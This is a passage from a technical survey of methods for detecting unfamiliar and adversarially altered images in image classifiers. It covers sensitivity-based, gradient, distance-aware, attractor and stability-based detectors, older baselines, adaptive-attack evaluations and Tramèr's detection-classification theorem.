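A detector in use has no clean copy of the image to compare against, so Yun and colleagues replace the measurement with two indirect tests. In the first test, small networks trained on clean images reconstruct earlier hidden states from the last one, and large errors concentrated in a few layers count as suspicious. In the second, the detector alters the image slightly and divides the change in the output probabilities by the change in the hidden states. The final score combines the two tests.

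## Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier is not guaranteed to become more sensitive away from its training data, so high sensitivity can fail as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Its advantage is that measuring it requires no examples of such inputs.

### Sensitivity far from the data

In the two-cloud classifier, the expansion at the probabilities depends only on an input's distance from the decision boundary, however improbable the input is. Suppose again that the class centres are four units apart and σ is 1. The table shows how well a rule that flags high expansions would separate three groups of unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones.

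| Unfamiliar inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Cloud centred 10 units out on the second class's side | 0.00 |
| Cloud centred 10 units out along the boundary | 0.86 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 10 around the midpoint | 0.16 |

Both clouds are far from the data, but the rule detects one fairly well and tends to score the other lower than ordinary inputs. Most of the noise also scores lower than ordinary inputs because it is far from the boundary. In this model, ranking by low confidence always gives the same AUCs as the rule.

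ReLU networks have a similar problem. They have a finite number of linear regions, so an input that moves outward in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves, where the Jacobian of the logits is constant. The gap between the two largest logits usually keeps growing, which pushes the confidence towards 1 and the expansion measured at the probabilities towards zero. In a ReLU network without biases, the Jacobian is constant along the whole ray from the origin. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (Fumero, Moschella and colleagues, 2025) points out that the output is then the Jacobian times the input.

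A network with one input *x* and a logit gap of 2 ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1) shows the pattern.

| *x* | Logit gap | Slope of gap | Confidence | Expansion at the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 |
| 100 | 101 | 1 | 1.0000 | below 10⁻⁴³ |

The FTLE is the same at 2 as at 100 when measured at the logit gap, but far lower at 100 when measured at the probabilities. In a tanh network, the neurons level off far from the data, so along nearly every ray even the hidden layers stop responding to changes in the input.

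Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, however, so no valid image lies arbitrarily far from the data. Sensitivity need not rise away from the data, but it may still be high for some unfamiliar photographs. For example, Kalita and Singh's noise test separated street numbers from CIFAR-10 images well, probably because many of the street numbers fell between the network's classes, like the cloud on the boundary.

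### Gradient norms

Several detectors use the gradient of a loss with respect to the network's weights, as the weight Fisher scores do. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) proposed GradNorm in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. It measures the length of the gradient of the KL divergence between the output probabilities and a uniform distribution. They found that normal images give longer gradients than improbable ones, so a short gradient counts as suspicious. Their main measure was the FPR95, here the share of improbable images that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images. GradNorm reduced the average FPR95 by up to 16.33% compared with the best earlier method.

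For the last layer, the score has a simple form. Let *h* be the last hidden state, *p* the output probabilities and *u* the uniform distribution. The gradient of Σ *u*ₖ ln(*u*ₖ/*p*ₖ) with respect to the weights is (*p* − *u*)*h*ᵀ, and its length is

‖*p* − *u*‖ × ‖*h*‖.

With ten classes, ‖*p* − *u*‖ is 0.94 when one class has a probability of 99%, 0.63 when two classes have 50% each, and 0 when all ten are equal. The score is therefore a measure of confidence multiplied by the length of the hidden state, and computing it requires no gradients. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that the success of gradient-based detectors does not show that gradients are necessary. It proposes a gradient-free method that outperforms earlier ones and takes less computation.

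As an input to a ReLU network moves outward along a ray, its hidden state usually grows and the network's confidence approaches 1. Both changes raise the GradNorm score, so a sufficiently distant input would score as more normal than any training image.

Other gradient scores treat long gradients as suspicious. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020) uses a "confounding label" that marks every class as correct. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) predicts that this label produces longer gradients for improbable images, and finds that gradients separate these images from normal ones better than activations or loss values do. But with softmax and cross-entropy, the confounding label would give the last layer GradNorm's gradient multiplied by the number of classes. The two opposite predictions can't both hold for the same images, layer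 and loss, so anyone using a gradient score has to check whether long or short gradients are suspicious.

The confounding-label score may also partly measure how complicated an image is. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* reports that the method works especially well when the normal and improbable datasets differ more in complexity. In one comparison in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, the normal dataset was the simplest one tested. Unfamiliar images as simple as the training images would be a harder test.

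Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that a gradient's length does not capture its direction. They project the gradient onto its main directions of variation, use the result in existing detection scores, and report better results on a wide range of tasks. Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use one gradient-based approach to detect both adversarial and improbable inputs, and report that it beats the best existing methods on each. An operator could not tell from such a combined alarm which of the two had occurred.

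### Distance-aware networks

A network's layers can map an unfamiliar image to almost the same hidden state as a familiar one, and no score computed from that state can then tell them apart. Distance-aware networks are meant to prevent this. For any two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, their hidden states *h* should satisfy

*a*‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖ ≤ ‖*h*(*x*₁) − *h*(*x*₂)‖ ≤ *b*‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖,

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. For small changes, this keeps every singular value of the Jacobian between *a* and *b*. The upper bound limits expansion, and the lower bound stops the network from merging inputs that are far apart. A detector can then measure how far an image's hidden state is from those of the training images, even if the classifier is confident.

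Residual blocks can satisfy both bounds. If a block's correction stretches changes by a factor of at most *c* < 1, the block multiplies distances by between 1 − *c* and 1 + *c*. Spectral normalization, which limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, can keep *c* small enough. But the bounds become loose in a deep network. With *c* = 0.9, 16 blocks could stretch a change up to 29,000-fold or shrink it by a factor of up to 10¹⁶. A layer that outputs fewer numbers than the image contains can't satisfy the lower bound in every direction, because its Jacobian must map some directions to zero.

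Cao and Zhang's deep hybrid model (2022) combines spectral normalization with a normalizing flow, a model that estimates how probable a hidden state is. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2025) compared it with other detectors on 15 pairs of normal and improbable datasets. Its AUC was at least 0.99 on all ten pairs with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the normal data, and between 0.76 and 0.83 on the five with ImageNet. The near-perfect results need some caution, because Mirzaei and Mathis used the published figure whenever it was higher than their own.

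Changing the images to mislead the detector reduced its AUC to below 0.05 on every pair. A large upper bound on expansion offers little protection, and the density estimate computed from the hidden state can add further sensitivity.

Distance between images is also a crude measure of unfamiliarity. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding 0.1 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image moves it a Euclidean distance of 5.5, about three times as far as an attack with a max-norm budget of 8/255 can move it. A network that preserved these distances exactly would treat the brightened image as more unusual than the attacked one.

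### Following an image to an attractor

An autoencoder's encoder, *E*, turns an image into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and its decoder, *D*, turns the code back into an image. Fumero and colleagues run the two in a loop:

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *E*(*D*(*z*ₜ)).

Unlike the layers of a classifier, the loop applies the same rule at every step, so it is a dynamical system in the ordinary sense. Many paths end at an attractor, a code that the loop leaves unchanged and that nearby codes approach. If the largest singular value *ρ* of the loop's Jacobian at the attractor is below 1, each step multiplies a nearby code's distance from the attractor by at most about *ρ*.

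To score an image, Fumero and colleagues follow its code for *N* steps and average its distance from the nearest attractor of the training images:

score = (1/*N*) Σ *d*(*z*ᵢ, *Z*\*),

where *Z*\* is the set of training attractors. The score is high if the path ends far from all of them, and it can also be high if the path ends at one of them after starting far away. Suppose the distance halves at each step. Over 20 steps, an image that starts one unit from the attractor scores about 0.1, and one that starts four units away scores about 0.4.

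They tested the score on ViT-MAE, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs. The attractors came from 2,000 training images. The table gives AUCs for separating ImageNet images from those in four other datasets.

| Score | SUN397 (scenes) | Places365 (scenes) | Textures | iNaturalist (plants and animals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path to attractors | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
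| Mahalanobis distance | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The path score is clearly the most consistent, although between 26% and 30% of unfamiliar images still passed as normal when the threshold accepted 95% of ImageNet images. But the comparisons are weak. The nearest-neighbour score averages the distances to 2,000 neighbours, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, so the average always includes other classes. Fumero and colleagues also did not report how well the starting code's distance from the nearest attractor works alone, which would show whether following the path improves detection.

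A smaller experiment with MNIST compared paths starting from training images with paths starting from random noise. As training went on, the two groups reached more similar attractors, but their paths became easier to tell apart. Checking only the endpoint can therefore miss an improbable input.

In their theory, each step of the loop moves a code towards a region of higher probability, provided the loop shrinks distances there. The proof largely assumes this result, because one of its premises is that codes closer to the attractors are more probable. A loop that shrank distances everywhere would also have only one attractor. With several attractors, the theorem can therefore apply only within a separate area around each one, and an unfamiliar image may start outside all of these areas.

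The method does not work directly with a classifier, which has no decoder to map its representations back to inputs. Fumero and colleagues suggest training a decoder for an existing encoder, or a separate autoencoder on its hidden states. The score would then depend partly on how well the added network had learned the data.

### AROS

Mirzaei and Mathis train attractors into the detector itself. Their method, AROS, gives normal and improbable inputs different stable equilibria, so that an input should return to the right one after an attacker has changed it slightly. It has five steps:

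1. Train a classifier on normal images with adversarial training, then remove its last layer. What remains is an encoder that turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it.
2. Fit a Gaussian cloud to the embeddings of each class and draw synthetic improbable embeddings from its outskirts. By default, each is less likely than 99.9% of the training embeddings.
3. Feed both kinds of embedding to a neural ODE that runs for five units of time.
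4. Train the neural ODE and a final two-way layer to tell the two kinds apart, with penalties that encourage stability. The final layer's two weight vectors are perpendicular, to keep the two kinds of equilibrium apart.
5. Use the final layer's probability that an input is improbable as its score.

The neural ODE moves an embedding *z* with velocity *h*(*z*), and an equilibrium is a point where the velocity is zero. A small displacement *δ* from equilibrium changes at the rate *Aδ*, where *A* is the Jacobian of *h*, and decays to zero if every eigenvalue of *A* has a negative real part. Calculating eigenvalues throughout training would be slow, so Mirzaei and Mathis use a sufficient condition, which requires each diagonal entry of *A* to be negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

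The matrix with rows (−2, 0.5) and (0.3, −1) meets this condition. Its eigenvalues are about −2.13 and −0.87, so over five units of time even the slower direction shrinks to 1.3% of its starting length. The penalties push the velocity at the training embeddings towards zero and are meant to push the Jacobian towards this form. (In the published formula, one penalty has the wrong sign, since minimizing it would raise the diagonal entries.)

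If training succeeds, small changes shrink for both kinds of input, so the FTLE across the neural ODE should be negative for both. AROS reduces sensitivity everywhere it can, so it relies on where the state ends up, rather than on sensitivity, to flag inputs.

To test this, Mirzaei and Mathis attacked the detector's score directly, altering normal images to look improbable and improbable images to look normal. The attacks used 1,000 gradient steps and a max-norm limit of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. The table compares AROS with RODEO, which had the second-highest average AUC under attack. RODEO learns from synthetic outlier images made with large pretrained models.

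| Normal / improbable images | AROS | AROS, attacked | RODEO | RODEO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 / street numbers | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-100 / street numbers | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet / textures | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet / iNaturalist | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
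| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Under attack, AROS had the highest AUC of nine detectors on 13 of the 15 pairs, tied on one and lost to RODEO on one. Without an attack, six of the other eight had a higher average AUC than AROS, and the deep hybrid model reached 0.93, so AROS makes sense mainly where someone has a reason to fool the detector. On brain scans from people with different stages of cognitive decline, AROS had an AUC of 0.81 without an attack and 0.62 with one.

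Mirzaei and Mathis also changed one component at a time. These are the AUCs for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

| Version | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| No stability penalties | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| No adversarial training of the encoder | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary final layer | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Random noise as the synthetic embeddings | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Real photographs of food added to the synthetic embeddings | 0.90 | 0.82 |

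The stability penalties matter most by far. Drawing the synthetic embeddings from the edges of the classes is little better than using random noise. Stability also helped classifiers that other researchers had designed to resist attack. With ordinary detection scores, three of these stabilized classifiers had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65 under attack on the same pair of datasets, compared with 0.16 to 0.28 for a classifier that had only adversarial training.

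These results may overstate AROS's robustness, because a stable system has small derivatives, which may leave a gradient-based attack without a useful direction to follow even if a successful change exists. Some of the other tests count against this explanation. AutoAttack, which includes a random search that needs no gradients, reduced the AUC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 only to 0.79, and a version that adapts its starting directions to the model reduced it to 0.76. Attacks made on other networks and transferred to AROS left the AUC at 0.82 or higher. But Mirzaei and Mathis had to drop parts of AutoAttack that require more than two classes, and none of the attacks was designed specifically for the neural ODE.

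The stability theory is also inconclusive, because it guarantees recovery only from changes below some unspecified size. The guarantee covers changes to the embedding, and the encoder may already have enlarged the attacker's change before that stage. The theory proves that a suitable neural ODE exists but doesn't show that training will find one.

The preprint *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) reports long training times, with 30 hours for CIFAR-10 and 430 hours for ImageNet on one graphics card. It also tests AROS on images with backdoor triggers, where results on CIFAR-10 ranged from 57% to 80% depending on the trigger. These triggers change some pixels but not the subject of the picture, so the embedding may remain within its class.

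### Agreement between generative models

A generative model can estimate the probability of an image, but this estimate is an unreliable way to detect unfamiliar images because such models often give them a higher probability than familiar ones. In *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, Glazunov (2025) instead examines how much the estimate depends on the model's exact weights. The thesis uses variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose encoders produce a range of possible codes for each image.

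Glazunov samples 200 sets of decoder weights that are all plausible given the training data, and each set *θ*ᵢ gives a likelihood *p*(*x*|*θ*ᵢ) for an image *x*. One score is the standard deviation of the 200 log-likelihoods. The other is the entropy −Σ *w*ᵢ ln *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the likelihood under *θ*ᵢ divided by the sum of all 200 likelihoods. A high standard deviation or a low entropy means that the likelihood varies widely between sets, which is treated as a sign that the image is improbable. A difference of 5 between two log-likelihoods makes one likelihood about 150 times the other, so even modest differences in log-likelihood lower the entropy considerably.

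The table gives AUCs for a VAE whose weights came from a method called stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

| Normal / improbable images | Average likelihood | Entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.404 | 0.973 | 0.996 |
| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 / street numbers | 0.604 | 0.846 | 0.925 |
| Street numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 0.879 | 0.947 |

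Testing each pair in both directions was important because the average likelihood detects clothing almost perfectly when the model is trained on digits, but does worse than chance at detecting digits when the model is trained on clothing. The standard deviation works well in both directions.

It also depends on how Glazunov obtained the weights. With SWAG, which needs less computation and estimates the plausible range of weights from how they move during training, the AUCs for the four rows were 0.20, 0.80, 0.71 and 0.59. The Monte Carlo method took about four times as long to train as an ordinary VAE, and every image then needs 200 likelihood estimates.

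These scores measure sensitivity to the weights rather than to the pixels. If the sampled weights differ only slightly, the standard deviation of the log-likelihood is approximately √(*g*ᵀ*Cg*), where *g* is its gradient with respect to the weights and *C* is the covariance of the samples. This is a gradient norm that emphasizes the directions in weight space that the training data leave most uncertain.

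Glazunov also found that a VAE trained only on the digits 0 and 1, with latent codes on the surface of a sphere, placed most images of a 9 in a hole between the codes for the two digits. Adversarial examples also tended to land in such holes. The thesis presents an algorithm that separates normal images, improbable images and two kinds of adversarial image.

### Which improbable inputs each measure can detect

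The measures respond to different properties of an unfamiliar input, so each misses a different group.

| Measure | Can detect | Is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion at the probabilities | Inputs between classes | Inputs with confident predictions |
| Expansion at the logits | Inputs in regions where the logits are unusually steep | Distant inputs in regions of ordinary steepness |
| GradNorm | Uncertain inputs and inputs with short hidden states | Confident inputs with long hidden states |
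| Distance-aware features | Inputs far from the training images, even with confident predictions | New objects in images close to the training images |
| Path to attractors | Inputs whose codes start or stay far from the training attractors | Inputs whose codes start near one |
| AROS | Inputs with embeddings outside the normal classes, including many attacked ones | Inputs with embeddings inside a normal class |
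| Agreement between generative models | Inputs on which the sampled models disagree | Inputs to which they all give similar likelihoods |

A detector should also tolerate covariate shift, such as noise in a photograph of a familiar object. Mirzaei and Mathis added Gaussian noise to both the familiar and the unfamiliar test images, so a detector had to ignore the noise and respond only to the unfamiliar subject. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUC of the deep hybrid model fell from 1.00 to 0.58, perhaps because its features preserved the distance the noise added. The AUC of AROS fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. Over 15 kinds of damage, including blur, fog and JPEG compression, AROS had an average AUC of 0.82, and the best other detector averaged 0.75.

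## Comparison with standard adversarial-example detectors

A detector that needs gradients or Jacobians should at least beat simpler methods. Researchers usually compare new detectors with some of five older ones, published between 2017 and 2019. Kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance detectors compare the network's hidden states for an image with those for ordinary images. Feature squeezing and noise tests alter the image slightly and measure how much the network's output changes.

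### Five older detectors

Kernel density measures how closely training images surround an image in the last hidden layer. If *h* is the image's hidden state and *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are those of the *n* training images in the predicted class, the score is

(1/*n*) Σ exp(−‖*h* − *h*ᵢ‖²/*s*²).

The bandwidth *s* sets how quickly a training image's contribution to the sum falls with distance. A training image at distance *s* adds 0.37, and one at distance 3*s* adds 0.0001. A low score is suspicious because an attack can change the class the network assigns to an image without bringing the image near that class's usual examples. Feinman and colleagues, who proposed the score in 2017, combined it with a measure of the network's uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues compared their Fisher detector with this combination.

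Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), from Ma and colleagues in 2018, estimates how many dimensions the data around an image fill. In *d* dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius *r* grows like *r*^*d*. If *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the distances to the *k* nearest ordinary images, the estimate is

LID = −1 / [(1/*k*) Σ ln(*r*ᵢ/*r*ₖ)].

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. Attacked images tend to have a higher LID, probably because they lie outside the thin region that ordinary images occupy. The detector computes the LID at each layer and combines the results with logistic regression.

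Mahalanobis distance measures how far a hidden state is from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread:

smallest value over all classes *c* of (*h* − *μ*ₓ)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*ₓ), with *μ*ₓ the average hidden state of class *c*.

*Σ* is the covariance matrix of hidden states within a class. Suppose two hidden values vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A deviation of 0.5 in the first value adds 0.25 to the score, while the same deviation in the second adds 25. Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced the detector in 2018 and used logistic regression to combine scores from several layers.

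Feature squeezing, from Xu and colleagues in 2018, simplifies the image and checks whether the prediction changes. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes the two ways it does this: reducing the number of colour levels and smoothing neighbouring pixels. The score is Σ|*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|, where *p* and *q* are the output probabilities before and after squeezing. It ranges from 0 to 2. If squeezing changes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 1.2. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) notes that the method needs no examples of attacks.

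The best-known noise test, from Roth and colleagues in 2019, adds random noise to an input and measures the average change in the gap between another class's logit and the predicted class's logit. It then subtracts the average change for clean images and divides by the standard deviation of that change. If noise raises the gap for clean images by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a rise of 3 gives a score of 5. A large rise suggests that the noise is undoing an attack. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies a noise test to radiological images and reports better accuracy and fewer false alarms than Mahalanobis distance.

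### The same images and attacks

Long and colleagues compared their masking-and-repair detector with four of these five, using the same networks and attacks. The first three columns below give AUCs averaged over six attacks, and over two networks for the CIFAR datasets. The last column gives results on one network for detectors trained only on the fast gradient sign method and tested on the other five attacks.

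| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with uncertainty | 0.949 | 0.922 | 0.893 | 0.535 |
| LID | 0.894 | 0.886 | 0.824 | 0.789 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.948 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.592 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.818 | 0.906 | 0.857 | 0.911 |
| Masking and repair | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.945 | 0.886 |

Masking and repair has the highest average on familiar attacks, but its lead over Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100 is only one point. On new attacks, plain feature squeezing does better. (The paper names Mahalanobis distance as the best older method on CIFAR-10, but its detailed results average higher for kernel density.)

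The kernel density detector fails on attacks it has not learned from. After learning from the fast gradient sign method, it had an AUC of 0.03 on an attack that repeats gradient steps, so it nearly always scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones. When it could learn from the repeated-step attack, its AUC on the same network was 0.98. Repeated steps probably push an image deep into the wrong class, where training images are dense. Sensitivity scores reverse in the same way when an attack continues beyond the decision boundary.

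The comparison includes no detector based on the Jacobian or Fisher information, and results for such detectors in other papers cannot be reliably compared with these. Within this study, LID's AUC on the Square attack was 0.91 with one CIFAR-10 network and 0.74 with another, so a smaller difference between two papers could come entirely from the choice of network.

Test conditions also differ. Some researchers count failed attacks as adversarial and others exclude them, and the permitted perturbation size varies widely. Some report accuracy at a threshold, which can't be compared directly with an AUC.

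### Newer detectors

Many detectors from the past two years score close to 100% on fixed attacks. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 statistics from an image, such as its high-frequency energy and the directions of its edges, and passes them to a small classifier. Its accuracy was 97.8% to 99.75% on familiar attacks and 86.2% to 99.6% on unfamiliar ones. Like the Lyapunov exponents of pixels, these statistics do not depend on the network, so they cannot show whether an image fools the network.

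In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) round each pixel up or down to a prime number, according to a secret key. With two decimal places, 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41. They then compare an image's neighbours in this rounded space with its neighbours in a hidden layer. They prove that rounding removes sufficiently small changes, but at four decimal places this is guaranteed only for changes of up to about 0.0018, less than half of one ordinary brightness step. Most attacks therefore alter the rounded image too. Kaul and colleagues argue that the image's neighbours in the two spaces still differ in that case.

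Many detectors score almost perfectly on fixed attacks, so comparing them on these attacks no longer shows which is strongest. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) reports AUCs above 0.99 on two attacks, but the attacker had access only to the classifier. A more informative test also gives the attacker access to the detector.

### Adaptive evaluation

An adaptive attack succeeds only if the network misclassifies the image and the detector fails to flag it. *VoteAlign* (2026) distinguishes adaptive attacks from those that target only the classifier. A sound test attacks each detector's own score, checks that every change to the image stays within the size limit and reports how often the attack fools the classifier. Otherwise, a weak attack can make a poor detector look good.

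Many published detectors lose most of their ability to detect adversarial examples in these tests. *Learning to Verify* gives results for CIFAR-10 with a max-norm perturbation budget of 8/255, where each attack targeted the detector in its row.

| Detector | AUC | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, simplified | 0.006 | 0% |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.03 | 0% |
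| Largest output probability | 0.03 | 0.5% |
| Energy, computed from all the logits | 0.02 | 0.6% |
| Second network trained against attacks | 0.79 | 39% |

Reversing a score with an AUC near 0 would not help for long, because an attacker who knew about the reversal could aim for an ordinary value. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave the label intact, and there Mahalanobis detection similarly fell from 100% to 0%.

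The second network starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the correct label from attacked images. The detector's score is one minus the probability that this network gives to the classifier's answer. Under direct attack, the detector missed 57% of successful attacks, which is still the best result among the recent detectors compared here at that budget. Its performance also depends on the type of perturbation. Against attacks with an L2 budget of 3, it caught 3% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on images of street numbers, but 62% on STL-10, another set of photographs.

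### Robust detection and robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why detectors usually fail. Suppose that, for a certain share of images, a classifier with a detector labels the clean image correctly without rejecting it, and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within distance *ε*. Then an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, can label at least the same share correctly under every change of up to *ε*/2.

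Tramèr constructs this classifier directly:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within *ε*/2 for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If no such image exists, guess.

If an attacker has moved an image by at most *ε*/2, the original is within reach of the search. The detector accepts the original, so the search always finds an accepted image. Any image it finds lies within *ε* of the original, by the triangle inequality. The detector never accepts an image with a wrong label in that range, so the returned label is correct.

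The result holds for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which excludes the usual way of measuring stickers or patches by their area. It concerns the worst possible change, so success against a list of fixed attacks does not satisfy its conditions. The search in the second step may take far too long to run. The theorem therefore leaves robust detection possible, but implies that it would yield a slow robust classifier without any more training data. Tramèr argues that computing power does not seem to be what limits robust classifiers today, so even a slow one would be a major advance.

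This gives a quick check on published claims. The sum of the false alarm rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate is an upper limit on the share of images it handles wrongly. An AUC alone is not enough for this calculation. The table applies the check to the five older detectors, treating their results on fixed attacks as if they covered the worst case. The last column gives the best robust classifiers that Tramèr used for comparison.

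| Detector | Dataset and attack size | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| LID | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, max norm of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Noise test | CIFAR-10, max norm of 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

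Four of the five claims imply a classifier better than any then known, as do the claims for 12 of the 14 detection methods that Tramèr examined. Later attacks broke a number of these methods. The noise test's claim is plausible by this standard but could still be false.

*Learning to Verify* also passes the check. Its CIFAR-10 figures add up to an error of about 70%, which implies a robust accuracy of about 30% at 4/255, well below the 79% that classifiers had already reached.

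### Sensitivity-based detectors under attack

Few sensitivity-based detectors have been tested against adaptive attacks. Researchers tested detectors based on Fisher scores, Lyapunov exponents of pixels, and masking and repair only on attacks aimed at the classifier. Razmjoo and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on attacks that were not designed to evade their gradient-based detector.

Karkar and colleagues' detector, which tracks the corrections in a residual network, resisted most attempts to evade it, but the attempts were short and could not use the detector's gradient. Yun and colleagues tested their layer-inconsistency detector more strongly. With the detector set to a 5% false alarm rate, attackers who had full knowledge of it reduced robust accuracy to between 21% and 23%.

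*PASA* (2024) adds noise to an image and measures the change in both the prediction and a map of the pixels that influenced it. One adaptive attack on it took about 26 seconds per image, 400 times as long as an ordinary attack. This slows attackers down, but 26 seconds per image would not stop a determined one.

Another group of detectors measures how easily a fresh attack changes the label. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes one called attack as defence (A²D), which counts the steps needed. It relies on attacked images being close to the decision boundary, so that a few steps are enough. This is less true when the original attack pushes an image far past the boundary.

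Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, present a detector of this type that held up in their own adaptive test. Let *q* be the predicted class's score minus the highest other score. The basic version runs a ten-step attack of L2 size at most *ε* on the input *z*, reaches *z*′, and estimates the local sensitivity as

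*L* = (*q*(*z*) − *q*(*z*′)) / (√2 *ε*).

Here *q*(*z*′) still refers to the class predicted for *z*, so it is negative if the label has changed. The detector flags an image if *q*(*z*) + *q*(*z*′) ≤ √2 *Lε*. Substituting the formula for *L* turns the right-hand side into *q*(*z*) − *q*(*z*′), and the condition becomes *q*(*z*′) ≤ 0. The sensitivity estimate cancels out, so the detector flags an image exactly when the detector's own attack on that image reaches or crosses the boundary.

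An attacked image always has a differently labelled image, the original, within *ε*, so a perfect search for such images would catch every attack. It would also flag every clean image that someone could attack with a perturbation of at most *ε*. The table gives results for the basic version.

| L2 budget | Clean CIFAR-10 images flagged | The same, after adversarial training | Clean ImageNet images flagged | ImageNet attacks that succeed and pass |
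|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15% | 4% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 30% | 7% | 9% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 18% | 25% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 30% | 34% | 2.8% |
| 1.0 | – | – | 55% | 0.8% |

The detector caught every adaptive attack on the standard CIFAR-10 network, but at an L2 budget of 0.5 it also rejects almost every clean image. That budget is small, since a max-norm attack of 8/255 can reach an L2 size of 1.74. A refined version of the detector, tested against max-norm attacks of only 2/255, caught every attack but also flagged 90.5% of clean images.

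Tramèr's theorem also works in reverse, and the proof uses nearly the same detector. If a classifier is robust to changes of *ε*/2, then rejecting every input that has a neighbour within *ε*/2 that the classifier labels differently gives a detector that is robust to changes of *ε*. The number of false alarms then depends on how many clean images lie close to a boundary. Adversarial training increases the distance between images and boundaries, which is why it reduced false alarms so much in the table.

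AROS, which uses stability to detect improbable inputs, also kept much of its performance when attackers targeted its score. Improbable inputs differ from adversarial examples, so its results are only weak evidence about detecting adversarial examples.

The next table compares the main families. "Runs" are passes of an image through the network.

| Family | What it measures | Access needed | Attack examples for training | Cost per input | Attacks tested | Adaptive attacks |
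|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and distance | Closeness to ordinary hidden states | Hidden layers, training images | Usually | One run and many comparisons | Six in the shared comparison | Yes; Mahalanobis distance failed |
| Squeezing and noise | Change in output after a mild alteration | Outputs | Not necessarily | One run per altered copy | Six for squeezing | Some; PASA became costlier to attack |
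| Fisher information | Change in probabilities as input or weights change | Gradients | For Zhao and colleagues' version | About one gradient per class | Up to five | Not in the original studies |
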